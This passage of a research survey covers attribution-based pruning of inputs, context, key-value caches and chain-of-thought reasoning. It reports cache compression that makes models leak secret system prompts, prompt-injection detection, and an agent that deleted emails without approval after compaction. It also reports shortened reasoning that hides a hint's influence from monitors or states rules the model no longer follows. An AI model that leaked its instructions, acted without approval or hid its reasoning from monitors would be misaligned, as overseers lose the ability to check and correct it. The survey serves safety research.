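| Very large | 0 | 0.72 | 1.30 |

The attribution to the stamp falls to zero, but 81% of the gap between the sites remains. The score is correct, because editing the stamp no longer changes the output, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model has stopped using the hospital to guess the diagnosis. Deleting the stamp and retraining would give the same model, but an auditor might find the zero score more reassuring than the deletion, since the stamp is still listed as an input.

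*Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) reports similar failures on artificial data. Penalizing a shortcut failed when it was highly correlated with relevant factors that the developer had not identified. When the shortcut was correlated only with known factors, penalizing it worked in linear models but not in neural networks.

Researchers have trained models to show low attribution to a sensitive input while behaving much the same. In an example from *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020), a model of personal income had no attribution to sex but had higher attributions to marital status and family relationship than before. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) conclude in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that attributions computed after training cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair.

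Copied attention maps have a similar weakness, since closely matching a teacher's maps does not guarantee robustness. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) trained small vision transformers to match a teacher's attention almost exactly, then measured robustness by dividing accuracy on unusual images, such as sketches, by accuracy on ordinary ones. In one run, this ratio was 0.437 when training stopped early and 0.490 after full training, while the attention pattern hardly changed. An auditor who compared only the attention maps would have missed the improvement. The early deficit in robustness came mostly from stopping too soon. After full training, two of three students were about as robust as models that had started from the teacher's weights.

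### Breaking the link between shortcut and label

The same methods have reduced models' real reliance on shortcuts. Ross and colleagues' penalty raised accuracy from 55% to about 96% on images where the patch no longer indicated the digit. Map matching improved all four student models' results on images of birds against the wrong background. A model that had only learned to produce better-looking attributions would not have improved on these tests.

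The useful check is therefore to compare the model's accuracy with that of a model trained without the attribution term, using test data in which the shortcut and any inputs that could replace it no longer predict the label. For the X-ray model, three tests give different results.

| Test images | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with very large penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Same two sites | 90% | 86% |
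| Same two sites, with stamps added or removed at random | 50% | 86% |
| New site, where neither feature is related to the diagnosis | 50% | 50% |

Testing at the new site shows that the model has only replaced the stamp with another shortcut. A test that randomises only the stamp misses this and makes the penalty look successful. Ross and colleagues' digit test avoided this problem because the digit itself was the only close substitute for the patch. Medical images and loan records usually contain many substitutes.

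When the concern is discrimination, comparing outcomes between groups serves the same purpose. In Begley and colleagues' example, the difference between men and women in the average predicted chance of a high income was 0.193 for the original model and 0.184 for the one with no attribution to sex. They also propose Shapley scores that divide this difference among the inputs. Those scores always add up to the full difference, so moving attribution from sex to marital status cannot make the total look smaller.

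Developers also need suitable data before the final test to choose the strength of the penalty, λ. Ross and colleagues warn that validation accuracy is a poor guide when the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data. They suggest raising λ until the penalty is about as large as the label error. Chormai and colleagues instead tuned every student on images with random digits, which a developer can do only after discovering the shortcut.

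## Pruning the context a language model reads

A language model's context is the text it receives before it answers. It can include a developer's instructions, a user's question, documents and a record of earlier work. Long contexts are slow and expensive to process, so developers remove the parts that seem to matter least. Some tools delete sentences before the model reads them. Others let the model read everything, then delete part of what it stored about the text. Developers usually do this without retraining the model, so it cannot learn a code based on which parts remain.

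### Scoring sentences by removing them

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, score each sentence by how much its removal changes the probability of an answer. Pruning with these scores takes five steps:

1. The model answers the question from the full context.
2. The software makes random versions of the context, leaving out each sentence with a probability of one half.
3. For each version, it computes the probability that the model would write the same answer, and converts this to log-odds.
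4. It fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present. A penalty on the weights sets most of them to zero.
5. It keeps the sentences with the highest weights, and the model answers again from those alone.

The linear model is:

log-odds of the original answer ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here *d* is the number of sentences, vᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* is present and 0 if not, and wᵢ is its attribution score. Suppose the answer has a 90% probability whenever a certain sentence is present and a 10% probability whenever it is absent. The log-odds are about 2.2 and −2.2, so the sentence's score is the difference, about 4.4.

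Because most answers depend on only a few sentences, 32 random versions of the context are often enough, even when it has 98 sentences. That still takes 32 times as much computation as writing the answer. For the pruning experiments, the researchers used 256 model calls per question.

The experiments used Llama-3-8B and 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. HotpotQA questions require facts from several short documents, and Natural Questions pairs Google searches with Wikipedia articles. The contexts averaged 42 sentences for HotpotQA and 103 for Natural Questions. On both datasets, pruning raised the average F1 score, which measures the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones.

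The method keeps the sentences behind the first answer, whether or not that answer was right. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that answers still improve because the model sometimes finds the right sentences but misreads them when other text distracts it. Pruning can correct that mistake, but not one that came from relying on the wrong sentences. In that case, the pruned context may leave out the evidence against the answer, just as pixels selected for a predicted class can leave out the evidence against that class.

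Llama-3-8B was better at judging whether its own answers were correct when given only the highest-scoring sentences than when given the full context. The same scores also exposed prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document. The injected text had the highest score more than 95% of the time, so a reviewer could check a few sentences instead of a whole article. But a system that pruned by these scores without a reviewer would probably keep the injection and delete the harmless text around it.

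Repeated information lowers the scores, as it does for correlated inputs. If five sentences state the fact in the example above, and the language model needs only one of them, each scores about 0.27 instead of 4.4. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that their linear model may fail in such cases. Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one. In their example, "He" in "He sometimes visits San Francisco" refers to Charlie, but to John if the sentence about Charlie is missing.

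### A cheaper version that uses attention

AT2, the small model described in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, gives every attention head a coefficient, multiplies each head's attention to a sentence by that coefficient, and adds the results. The coefficients come from ablations on 2,000 training examples, which take about 64,000 runs of the language model. After that, scoring a new context takes less than half the time of one run.

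On 4,000 HotpotQA questions, pruning with AT2 improved answers more than pruning with 32 ablations per question or with a plain average of the attention weights. The average is unreliable because attention heads serve different functions. When a model reported the length of a player's shortest field goal, one head attended to the three distances in the article, while others attended to unrelated words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that averaging came close to AT2 on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

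### Pruners that judge relevance

Trained pruners don't need an answer to explain, so they can select text before the main model has written anything. In *Provence*, Chirkova, Formal and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to read a question with a retrieved passage and mark the sentences worth keeping, which can be none or all of them. For the training labels, they had Llama-3-8B answer questions and cite the sentences it used. They report little or no loss of answer quality.

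Provence selects sentences by their relevance to the question, whereas ContextCite scores them by their effect on the model's answer. If the main model misreads a sentence, ContextCite can identify that sentence as the source of the mistake. If the model learned a fact in training, ContextCite may give a low score to a sentence that states it, while a relevance pruner would probably keep that sentence. Provence prunes only retrieved passages, so it does not remove the developer's instructions.

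### Evicting text from the key-value cache

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every attention head stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the model generates the next token, each head compares a new list, the query, with all the stored keys. The comparison produces attention weights that add up to 1, which the head uses to compute a weighted average of the values. The stored keys and values form the key-value cache, which saves the model from processing the whole text again for every new token.

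The cache grows with the text. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *H2O*, give the example of a model with 30 billion parameters that needs 180 GB of cache to process 128 texts of 1,024 tokens each. Their method sets a limit on the number of entries. When the cache is full, it deletes, or evicts, the entry that has received the least attention so far, while protecting recent tokens. The score of token *i* is:

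sᵢ = sum of αᵢ(t) over every step t since token *i* entered the cache

Here αᵢ(t) is the attention weight that token *i* receives at step *t*. An evicted entry is not available at later steps.

*SnapKV* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) scores tokens by adding up only the attention they receive from a short window at the end of the prompt. It also raises the scores of tokens next to a high-scoring one, because otherwise the model might keep only the country code of a phone number and make up the rest. With 1,024 cache entries, a model could still find a planted sentence in most documents of up to 380,000 tokens.

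The two formulas can rank tokens differently. Suppose token A receives weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0 and 0 over four steps, and token B receives 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.3. H2O scores A at 0.9 and B at 0.5, so it would evict B first. SnapKV with a two-step window scores A at 0 and B at 0.5, so it would evict A first.

### Why attention is a rough score

An attention weight measures how much of a token's value a head uses, but not what that value contains or whether later layers use the result. The first token in a text often receives a great deal of attention, whatever it is. In a small test on one model, Garcia (2026), in *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need*, found that the first token received about 75% of the attention paid to the prompt. Other tokens near the start and end of the prompt received less than half their even share, although removing them ruined the model's answers.

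Scores also depend on which question the model is answering when the software computes them. Li, Huang and colleagues gave a model different questions about the same document and found that the important positions changed with the question. Scores computed for one question can therefore be a poor guide to which positions matter for the next.

*When to Evict, Not What to Keep* (Kang and Yoo, 2026) shows that predicting attention more accurately does not always improve performance. Removing SnapKV's adjustment for neighbouring tokens reduced the loss of attention that the model would later need by 11.5%, but it also lowered average performance on long-text tasks by 1.7 points. Delaying eviction was much more effective. Across five models and three cache sizes, SnapKV averaged 35.3 points when it evicted entries before the answer began. With the same scoring rule, it averaged 44.2 when it waited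 until the model had written two tokens, compared with 44.3 for the full cache.

### Two instructions in one compressed prompt

Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, tested how five eviction policies affect instructions in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. H2O, SnapKV and TOVA use attention scores. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones, and K-Norm scores entries by the size of their keys.

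An initial test with StreamingLLM used 541 prompts containing instructions that a program can check, such as answering in a particular language. Some types of instruction failed at much lower compression than others. These differences appeared sooner when a prompt contained several instructions, so the difficulty of the individual instructions could not be the only cause.

In the main experiment, each system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) had two parts that competed for space in the cache. The "defence" told the model to keep its instructions secret and to refuse requests for them. The "directive" gave it a task. The researchers compressed only the system prompt, then sent either an ordinary request, to test whether the model followed the directive, or a request to repeat all its previous instructions. They measured leakage as the share of the directive's text that appeared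 in the reply.

When the defence came first, the models still followed the directive well, even at high compression. Leakage was low with little compression, rose sharply as compression increased, and fell again at very high compression because the models no longer had the text to leak. Tests of ordinary requests would have missed almost all of this failure.

The cache entries each policy evicted help explain the result. The policies that best preserved the directive kept a high percentage of its entries and evicted more of the defence. StreamingLLM and SnapKV evicted the directive and the defence most unevenly and were the most likely to leak. K-Norm evicted both parts at nearly equal rates but still lost accuracy and leaked, because it kept the wrong tokens within each part.

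The models stopped following the directive at much lower compression when it came first than when it came later. The later instruction usually had priority, although swapping the order did not exactly reverse the pattern, which varied with the policy and model.

Chen and colleagues tried two corrections that leave the total number of entries unchanged. A whitelist protects chosen words, in this case the part of the defence that told the model not to disclose anything and gave the wording of the refusal. Fair eviction keeps the same share of each instruction:

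entries kept from an instruction = total entries kept × (its length ÷ total length)

If the defence has 60 tokens, the directive has 40 and the cache has room for 50, fair eviction keeps 30 tokens of the defence and 20 of the directive. The next table shows the improvement from each correction, averaged over compression of 40% to 70%. Improvement is half the gain in directive accuracy plus half the fall in leakage, in percentage points.

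| Policy | Whitelist, Llama 3 | Whitelist, Qwen2.5 | Fair eviction, Llama 3 | Fair eviction, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 19.6 | 16.9 | 22.0 | 18.3 |
| SnapKV | 5.1 | 12.4 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| TOVA | 2.8 | 7.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| H2O | 2.0 | 11.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| K-Norm | 0.1 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

All 20 results are positive, but five are smaller than their reported margins. StreamingLLM, which uses no attention scores, benefited most. Both corrections require someone to mark the instructions in advance, and the whitelisted words no longer fit in the cache once compression exceeds 70%. The experiments covered a fixed system prompt compressed beforehand, not eviction during a conversation.

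### Random eviction with the prompt protected

In *Random Attention*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether attention scores identify the cache entries a model needs better than chance, using models that write long chains of thought. Their method keeps the whole prompt and evicts entries from the model's earlier reasoning at random, separately in each attention head. They compared it with SnapKV and three newer scoring methods on mathematics, science and programming problems, mostly with about a quarter of the usual cache.

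In 60 comparisons on three models, random eviction was significantly better in 31 and significantly worse in one. It also produced text 32% to 43% faster than TriAttention, the strongest of the scoring methods, because it computes no scores.

The researchers then applied the same rule about the prompt to all the methods. The table shows accuracy on mathematics problems for Qwen3-4B and on science questions for Phi-4-reasoning. R-KV adds a penalty for repeated content to SnapKV's score, and VaSE also uses the size of the stored values.

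| Method | Mathematics, prompt unprotected | Mathematics, prompt protected | Science, prompt unprotected | Science, prompt protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 93.9% | 93.9% | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| SnapKV | 70.3% | 82.9% | 44.2% | 66.7% |
| R-KV | 81.0% | 81.2% | 63.6% | 65.5% |
| VaSE | 80.9% | 81.2% | 56.2% | 66.4% |
| Most recent tokens | 24.6% | 84.3% | 32.3% | 65.8% |
| Random | 45.9% | 87.4% | 43.4% | 67.8% |

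Most of the difference between methods came from how much of the question they happened to keep. SnapKV kept the least of it and gained 12.6 and 22.5 points from the new rule. Its scores had therefore ranked parts of the question too low while the model was still working on the answer.

Random eviction works on the rest because models repeat the results they still need, and every head has its own copy. When the researchers planted a fact in the reasoning and kept it in only one head, the model recalled it in at most 3% of trials. Recall rose to 60% with the best two heads and 99% with all eight.

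The scores are more useful for a fact that appears only once. Wang, Qiu and colleagues stated a passcode once, ran 57 rounds of eviction, and then asked the model for it. The model never recalled the passcode after random eviction, but recalled it in 0.4% of trials with SnapKV, 1.6% with TriAttention, 34% with VaSE and 84% with R-KV. TriAttention, the most accurate scoring method overall, almost always lost the passcode, which resembles an instruction that a user gives once in a long conversation.

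Garcia found a similar pattern in questions about documents. Seven eviction policies, including H2O, SnapKV and random choice, produced almost useless answers until Garcia reserved 10% of the cache for each end of the prompt. Across seven models, that change recovered 69% to 90% of the quality achieved without eviction. The choice of score then made less difference, though the difference was not always negligible. Random eviction also compares less well on very long texts. In a search for a planted sentence in 64,000 tokens, keeping the most recently used entries and protecting both ends of the prompt recovered 40% of full performance, while random eviction recovered 15% with twice the cache.

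### Instructions lost in summaries

Many AI agents shorten a long context by having a language model summarise it, which developers call compaction. Compaction can remove an instruction while the task continues, although it doesn't prune by attribution. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until instructed. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The summary had dropped the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions, including 28 of the 30 in which the agent deleted emails.

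In broader tests, the summaries and other shortening methods kept an average of 17% of such instructions. LLMLingua-2, which uses a small trained model to remove redundant tokens, kept none. Keeping only the five most recent turns also preserved none, so the problem also affects methods that don't score tokens. A separate tool that copied the user's constraints into the shortened context preserved more than 90%.

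Ordinary benchmarks can miss this damage. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that task scores barely changed when models with very long context limits had to compact their context early. But in real programming sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

Cache compression has the same gap in testing. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) notes that the eviction methods it reviews aim for speed or accurate text prediction, and that none of their evaluations checks whether safety training survives. Ni and Lao (2026) found in *AnchorKV* that compressing the cache alone weakened a model's refusals of harmful requests.

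### The logged prompt and the prompt in use

A log of the full prompt records what people sent to the model, but not what remained available to it. If a compressed model leaks its instructions and an auditor finds a clear secrecy instruction in the log, the auditor may conclude that the model ignored it, even though the cache software had deleted most of it. Rerunning the logged prompt on an uncompressed model might not reproduce the leak, because Chen and colleagues' models leaked little without compression. The auditor might then dismiss the leak as chance. This scenario is inferred from the measured behaviour, and Chen and colleagues did not test auditors.

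The remedy depends on the type of pruning. Provence and ContextCite produce a shorter text, and compaction produces a summary, so a developer can save the exact text the model received. Cache eviction often leaves no single text to save, because each attention head can keep different tokens. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, has 36 layers with two sets of keys and values each, so it could hold 72 different selections of tokens from one prompt.

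Even a complete list of the surviving cache entries can mislead an auditor, because evicted text may also have influenced the answer. A model usually processes the whole prompt before eviction begins, so the stored values for later tokens may already contain information from earlier ones. Kang and Yoo also show that two answer tokens written with the full cache can guide the rest of the answer after most of the prompt has been evicted. An auditor therefore needs the original prompt as well as the mask.

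If a developer prunes a system prompt once, using average scores from ordinary requests, text that rarely matters is especially likely to be deleted. Suppose a safety instruction scores 5 on one request in 1,000 and 0.01 on the others. Its average is about 0.015. A formatting instruction that scores 0.2 on every request has an average about 13 times as high, so the developer would delete the safety instruction first. Accuracy on ordinary requests would hardly change.

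Scoring the context separately for each request could avoid this. If the model refuses a dangerous request because of the safety instruction, ContextCite should give that instruction a high score, since removing it would make the refusal less likely. A cache that evicts entries before the request arrives cannot use these scores.

The evidence for this risk is still indirect. Chen and colleagues measured the loss of a secrecy instruction that ordinary requests did not need, but the instruction's position explains at least part of the loss, because reordering the instructions changed the results. Wang, Qiu and colleagues showed that pruning by attention scores can discard even the question a model is answering. A direct test would place the same safety instruction at several points in a prompt, vary how often requests call for it, and record the instruction's score and the model's behaviour.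 Some auditors would then receive only the full log and others the log with the eviction record, to test whether and how much the record helps them find the cause of the behaviour.

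## Shortening the reasoning a language model writes

A language model's chain of thought is an input to its answer, because the model uses everything it has written so far to produce each new token. Developers can therefore prune it like other inputs, by scoring every token and deleting those that matter least to the answer. They usually prune only the training examples, from which the model learns to write shorter reasoning. A monitor can then read all the reasoning the model writes, but the model may stop writing something the monitor needs. *Think Clearly* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead evicts reasoning from the model's cache, so the model can no longer use everything it wrote.

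### Training on shortened text

Xia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TokenSkip*, shorten a model's reasoning in five steps:

1. The model solves training problems with full reasoning, and the developer discards the wrong answers.
2. LLMLingua-2, a small separate model, gives each token of the reasoning a probability of being important.
3. For each problem, the developer picks a share of tokens to keep, between 50% and 100%, and deletes the lowest-scoring ones.
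4. The model trains on the question, the chosen share, the shortened reasoning and the answer.
5. In use, the developer states a share, and the model writes reasoning of roughly that length.

LLMLingua-2 was trained on labels from GPT-4. Its scores estimate how important a word looks in the text, not how much the word contributes to the output of the model that wrote the text, so they are only a proxy for attribution scores.

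On school maths problems, TokenSkip cut the reasoning of Qwen2.5-14B from 313 to 181 tokens on average, and accuracy fell by less than 0.4 points. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B lost more accuracy, dropping from 86.2% to 78.2% as its reasoning shrank from 213 to 113 tokens. Cutting its reasoning off at about the same length instead left it with 7.0% accuracy.

The shortened text is hard to read but not meaningless. In one problem, Marcus is half Leo's age and five years younger than Deanna, who is 26. The shortened reasoning starts "break down Deanna 26 Marcus five younger 26 - 5 21". Llama-3.1-8B could turn this back into full sentences, and Xia and colleagues argue that the reasoning therefore remains interpretable. But the restored version included equations such as M = D − 5, which appear in neither the original nor the shortened text. A monitor that relied on restored text could read steps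 that the model never wrote.

### Scores from inside the model

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, replace the outside scorer with attribution scores from the model itself. Their method, MIST, combines two scores for each token:

necessity = log p(answer | full reasoning) − log p(answer | full reasoning with the token erased)

sufficiency = log p(answer | the token's activity alone) − log p(answer | no reasoning)

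To erase a token, the method sets the model's internal activity at that position to zero. To measure sufficiency, it copies the token's original activity into a run in which the model sees the question but no reasoning. If erasing a token lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.9 to 0.6, its necessity is 0.41. If adding the token's activity raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.2, its sufficiency is 0.69.

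The two scores rank tokens very differently, with an average correlation of −0.07, so MIST puts them on the same scale and takes a weighted average. Measuring the scores exactly would require extra runs for every token, so MIST uses first-order Taylor estimates, which need only two backward passes for each piece of reasoning. The estimated and exact necessity scores agreed on 81% of the tokens in the top half, compared with 50% by chance.

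Zhao and colleagues then followed TokenSkip's training procedure. The table shows averages over five settings, which kept 50% to 90% of the tokens in the training examples.

| Model and test | Text saved, MIST | Accuracy change, MIST | Text saved, TokenSkip | Accuracy change, TokenSkip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, school maths | 21.3% | −2.4% | 20.0% | −4.3% |
| Mistral-7B, school maths | 13.4% | −1.3% | 10.4% | −2.1% |
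| Qwen2.5-1.5B, competition maths | 9.3% | +5.3% | 10.2% | −4.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, competition maths | 10.6% | +1.2% | 13.8% | −2.3% |

MIST preserved accuracy better in all four cases. The reductions were smaller than the 30% average cut in the training examples because nothing forces the trained model to keep to the requested length.

### Which words the scores remove

When MIST deleted half the tokens from school maths solutions, it kept 75% of the numbers and 66% of the mathematical operators. Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, found a similar pattern with a method much like the backward selection that Carter and colleagues used on images. They scored each deletion by how it affected the probability of the remaining reasoning and the answer. Symbols were kept longest, while pronouns and other referring words were among the first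 deleted. They report that removing 30% of the tokens mostly affected the surface of the text and left its meaning largely intact.

Those results come from maths, where most of the argument is in the numbers. A monitor may need to identify whose opinion the model followed, and referring words convey that kind of information.

Scores based on the answer can also undervalue a sentence that explains the answer. Suppose a prompt mentions that a doctor's colleagues favour diagnosis C, and the model writes, "The colleagues favour C, so I'll choose C." If the model would still choose C without that sentence, because the hint remains in the prompt, the sentence has a necessity score near zero, and pruning may delete the only sign that the hint mattered. If the model needs the sentence to reach C, the sentence should score high and pruning should keep it. Mishra found a related problem when scoring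 attention heads by the final answer.

This argument is a prediction based on how the scores work. A search found no tests of monitorability on models trained with TokenSkip, MIST or similar token pruning. The closest result is in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested other safety properties of Qwen3-8B with TokenSkip.

| Measure | Original | With TokenSkip |
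|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to harmful requests | 68.8% | 65.3% |
| Harmful multi-step tasks completed (lower is safer) | 55.5% | 54.3% |
| Recognises that a question has no answer in the text | 75.8% | 75.0% |
| Accuracy in 29 languages | 65.9% | 60.3% |

Safety changed little, and multilingual accuracy fell most. These tests measure the model's behavior, not whether its reasoning would help a monitor predict or explain that behavior. Zeng and colleagues describe TokenSkip as training-free, but Xia and colleagues train the model in the original, so the two versions may differ.

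A direct test would shorten the same training texts to the same length with MIST, with TokenSkip and by random deletion, then train a model on each version. It would add misleading hints to prompts and count how often a monitor noticed the hints' influence on each model. Researchers have already run similar tests on models that learned to write less through rewards for brevity.

### Brevity rewards and faithfulness

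Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three models on 2,223 competition maths problems. No software scored or deleted tokens, so each model found its own way to save words. The researchers compared three kinds of pressure:

- ThinkPrune cuts off the model's output at a fixed limit and rewards a correct answer only if it comes before the cut.
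- L1 states a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it in either direction.
- GLP, or group length penalty, gives a correct answer a higher reward if it is shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

They tested L1 with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which makes five settings per model and 15 in all.

Reasoning is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. Nobody can observe this directly, so Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured whether the reasoning helps an observer predict the model's behaviour. Another language model, the predictor, sees a question and the tested model's answer. It then guesses how the tested model will answer a similar question, such as one about a patient who differs only in genetic risk of diabetes. It guesses once without the original reasoning and once with it. The faithfulness score is the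 share of the possible improvement that the reasoning provides:

faithfulness = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For the original Olmo3-7B, predictors were right 64.2% of the time without the reasoning and 77.9% with it. The gain is 13.7 points out of a possible 35.8, so the score is 38.4%.

Inconsistent answers limit this score. If a model gives its most common answer to a question only 60% of the time, a predictor can be right at most 60% of the time, however good the reasoning is. The researchers estimated consistency by asking each question ten times and recording how often the model gave its most common answer.

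Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. The table shows five of the 15.

| Model and method | Reduction in reasoning | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GLP | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, ThinkPrune | 42% | 29.8% | 29.6% | 90.9% | 91.3% |
| Olmo3-7B, ThinkPrune | 29% | 38.4% | 38.5% | 91.9% | 91.5% |
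| Qwen3-4B, GLP | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% | 89.1% | 84.9% |
| Olmo3-7B, L1 with 512-token target | About 70% | 38.4% | 21.5% | 91.9% | 84.7% |

Qwen3-8B with GLP wrote 65% less and became more faithful, although the margins of error for its two scores overlap slightly. Its consistency did not change, so the shorter text was at least as useful to the predictors as the longer one. Across all 15 settings, changes in faithfulness correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46). In eight of the 11 settings where faithfulness fell, lower consistency accounted for more than half of the loss.

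On a diabetes prediction task, training Olmo3-7B with L1's 1,000-token target reduced faithfulness from 76.7% to 11.8%. The original model predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no diabetes for 99% of the others, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After training, it predicted diabetes in 91% of its answers about patients with diabetic levels, about half of those about patients with prediabetic levels, and a quarter of those about patients with normal levels. Its reasoning still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. Restoring the missing words would not fix this, because the model no longer reliably follows the rule given in its reasoning.

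The reasoning also became less useful in some cases. When the change to a question altered the model's answer, the original models' reasoning already lowered predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 points. After training, it lowered accuracy by a further 3 to 8 points in ten of the 15 settings.

### Detecting a hint's influence

Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured monitorability by adding a hint to a prompt and asking a monitor, which saw only the reasoning, whether the hint had influenced the answer. In one test, the model helped a user make a decision, and the hint revealed the user's views. In another, the hint was a claim that most colleagues believed a particular wrong answer to a medical question, or that doctors most often chose it.

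Some answers match the hint by coincidence, so the score first estimates how many the hint must have caused. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 20% of the time without the hint and 50% with it. At least 30 of those 50 points, or 60% of the hinted answers, are due to the hint. A monitor that flags 45% of the hinted answers then gets a detection rate of 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75, and one that flags 60% or more gets the maximum of 1. The full score also counts false alarms:

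monitorability = detection rate × √(correct rejections without the hint × correct rejections with it)

The last term covers cases where the hint was present but the model gave a different answer. If both rejection rates are 0.9, the score is 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

Monitors could still detect the influence of users' views. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below the original model, even when its reasoning was up to 70% shorter. Very short reasoning texts often summarised the user's profile and then related the answer to it.

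The medical hints were harder to detect after heavy compression. Most trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but all three models trained with L1's 512-token target fell by more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B, for example, fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The loss depended more on how far training had shortened a model's reasoning than on the final length. Olmo3-7B with this target wrote more than Qwen3-8B did with ThinkPrune, but it scored 0.49, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.83.

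The hint's influence disappeared from the reasoning in two ways. With the 512-token target, the monitor classified Qwen3-8B as ignoring the hint in 40% of its hinted answers, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often kept the hint but presented it as agreeing with a medical argument. The share of such cases rose from 11% to 37%. A monitor that only searched for the word "colleagues" would find it in some of these texts but would not detect that the hint had decided the answer.

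Some models also became easier to mislead. In Olmo3-7B, GLP raised the effect of the hint about what doctors most often chose by 14 percentage points, from 25 to 39. Monitorability does not measure this change, because a model can follow hints more often while still disclosing that it used them.

The tests used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and did not cover long tasks in which an agent might hide a second goal. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite mixed earlier evidence. A length penalty had no consistent effect on monitorability in one study and reduced it in toy tasks in another.

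### Reasoning that is sufficient for the answer

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tested a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, and graded all of its reasoning instead of looking for one hint. They first trained it to write less while answering science questions. The model attempted each question eight times and earned one point for each correct answer. If all eight were correct, attempts longer than the median lost part of their point, and the longest lost all of it. After 200 training steps, the model's median reasoning length on science questions had fallen 66%, from 681 to 230 tokens.

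A language model then graded the reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, the two properties that Emmons and colleagues proposed. The monitorability score is the square root of the product of the two grades, so a text graded 4 for legibility and 3 for coverage scores 3.46.

| Test | Score before | Score after 100 steps | Score after 200 steps | Accuracy before | Accuracy after 200 steps |
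|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 50.4% | 44.3% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 | 77.9% | 58.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (14 subjects) | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 | 78.6% | 75.5% |

Accuracy on AIME fell by 19 points, a large drop even for a test with only 60 problems, though Anwar and colleagues call the effect on accuracy slight. An ordinary accuracy check would have detected this drop. On MMLU-Pro, where accuracy fell by three points, monitorability also fell least.

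Training for short, correct answers rewards reasoning that is sufficient for the task, but a monitor may need more. In one example, a multiple-choice question asked which of ten statements about neural networks was true. The compressed model wrote that many were false, named option H and stopped. After further training, it briefly checked nearly every option and again chose H. Both answers were correct, but only the longer text would show a reader why the model had rejected the alternatives. Training for brevity could also remove information about the model's behaviour. If a model can choose an action from the prompt alone, a reward for brevity gives it no reason to explain its choice.

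### Recovering lost information

To reverse the loss, Anwar and colleagues trained the compressed model to write reasoning that reveals more about its output. Their objective is the mutual information between the two, given the prompt, so the reasoning earns nothing for what the prompt already reveals. The model writes several pieces of reasoning for each prompt, each followed by an output, and each piece earns this reward:

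reward = [log p(output | its own reasoning) − log(average p(output | each piece of reasoning))] ÷ output length

All the probabilities also depend on the prompt. Suppose the model makes two attempts, and the first ends in the one-token output A. If A has a probability of 0.9 after the first attempt's reasoning and 0.1 after the second's, the average is 0.5 and the reward is log(0.9 ÷ 0.5) = 0.59. If A has a probability of 0.9 after both, the reward is 0, because knowing which reasoning the model wrote doesn't help a reader predict the output.

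The training also caps rewards, so the model gains most by improving its least informative reasoning. A penalty limits changes in the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning. Without it, the model could raise its reward by giving ordinary phrases private meanings, much as a selector and predictor can develop a code based on which pixels remain. The method needs no labels for bad behaviour and no feedback from a monitor.

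On GPQA-Diamond, the further training recovered 56% of the average loss in monitorability, a rise from 3.48 to about 3.66, and kept 80% of the token savings. It recovered 42% of the loss and kept 82% of the savings on MMLU-Pro, and recovered 24% and kept 73% on AIME. Scores on GPQA-Diamond improved with each of three grading models. Accuracy also rose a little on all three tests but stayed below its original level.

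The mutual-information objective may not be necessary for this kind of recovery. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that simply rewarding longer reasoning was competitive in the compression experiment, so some of the improvement may come from letting the model write more.

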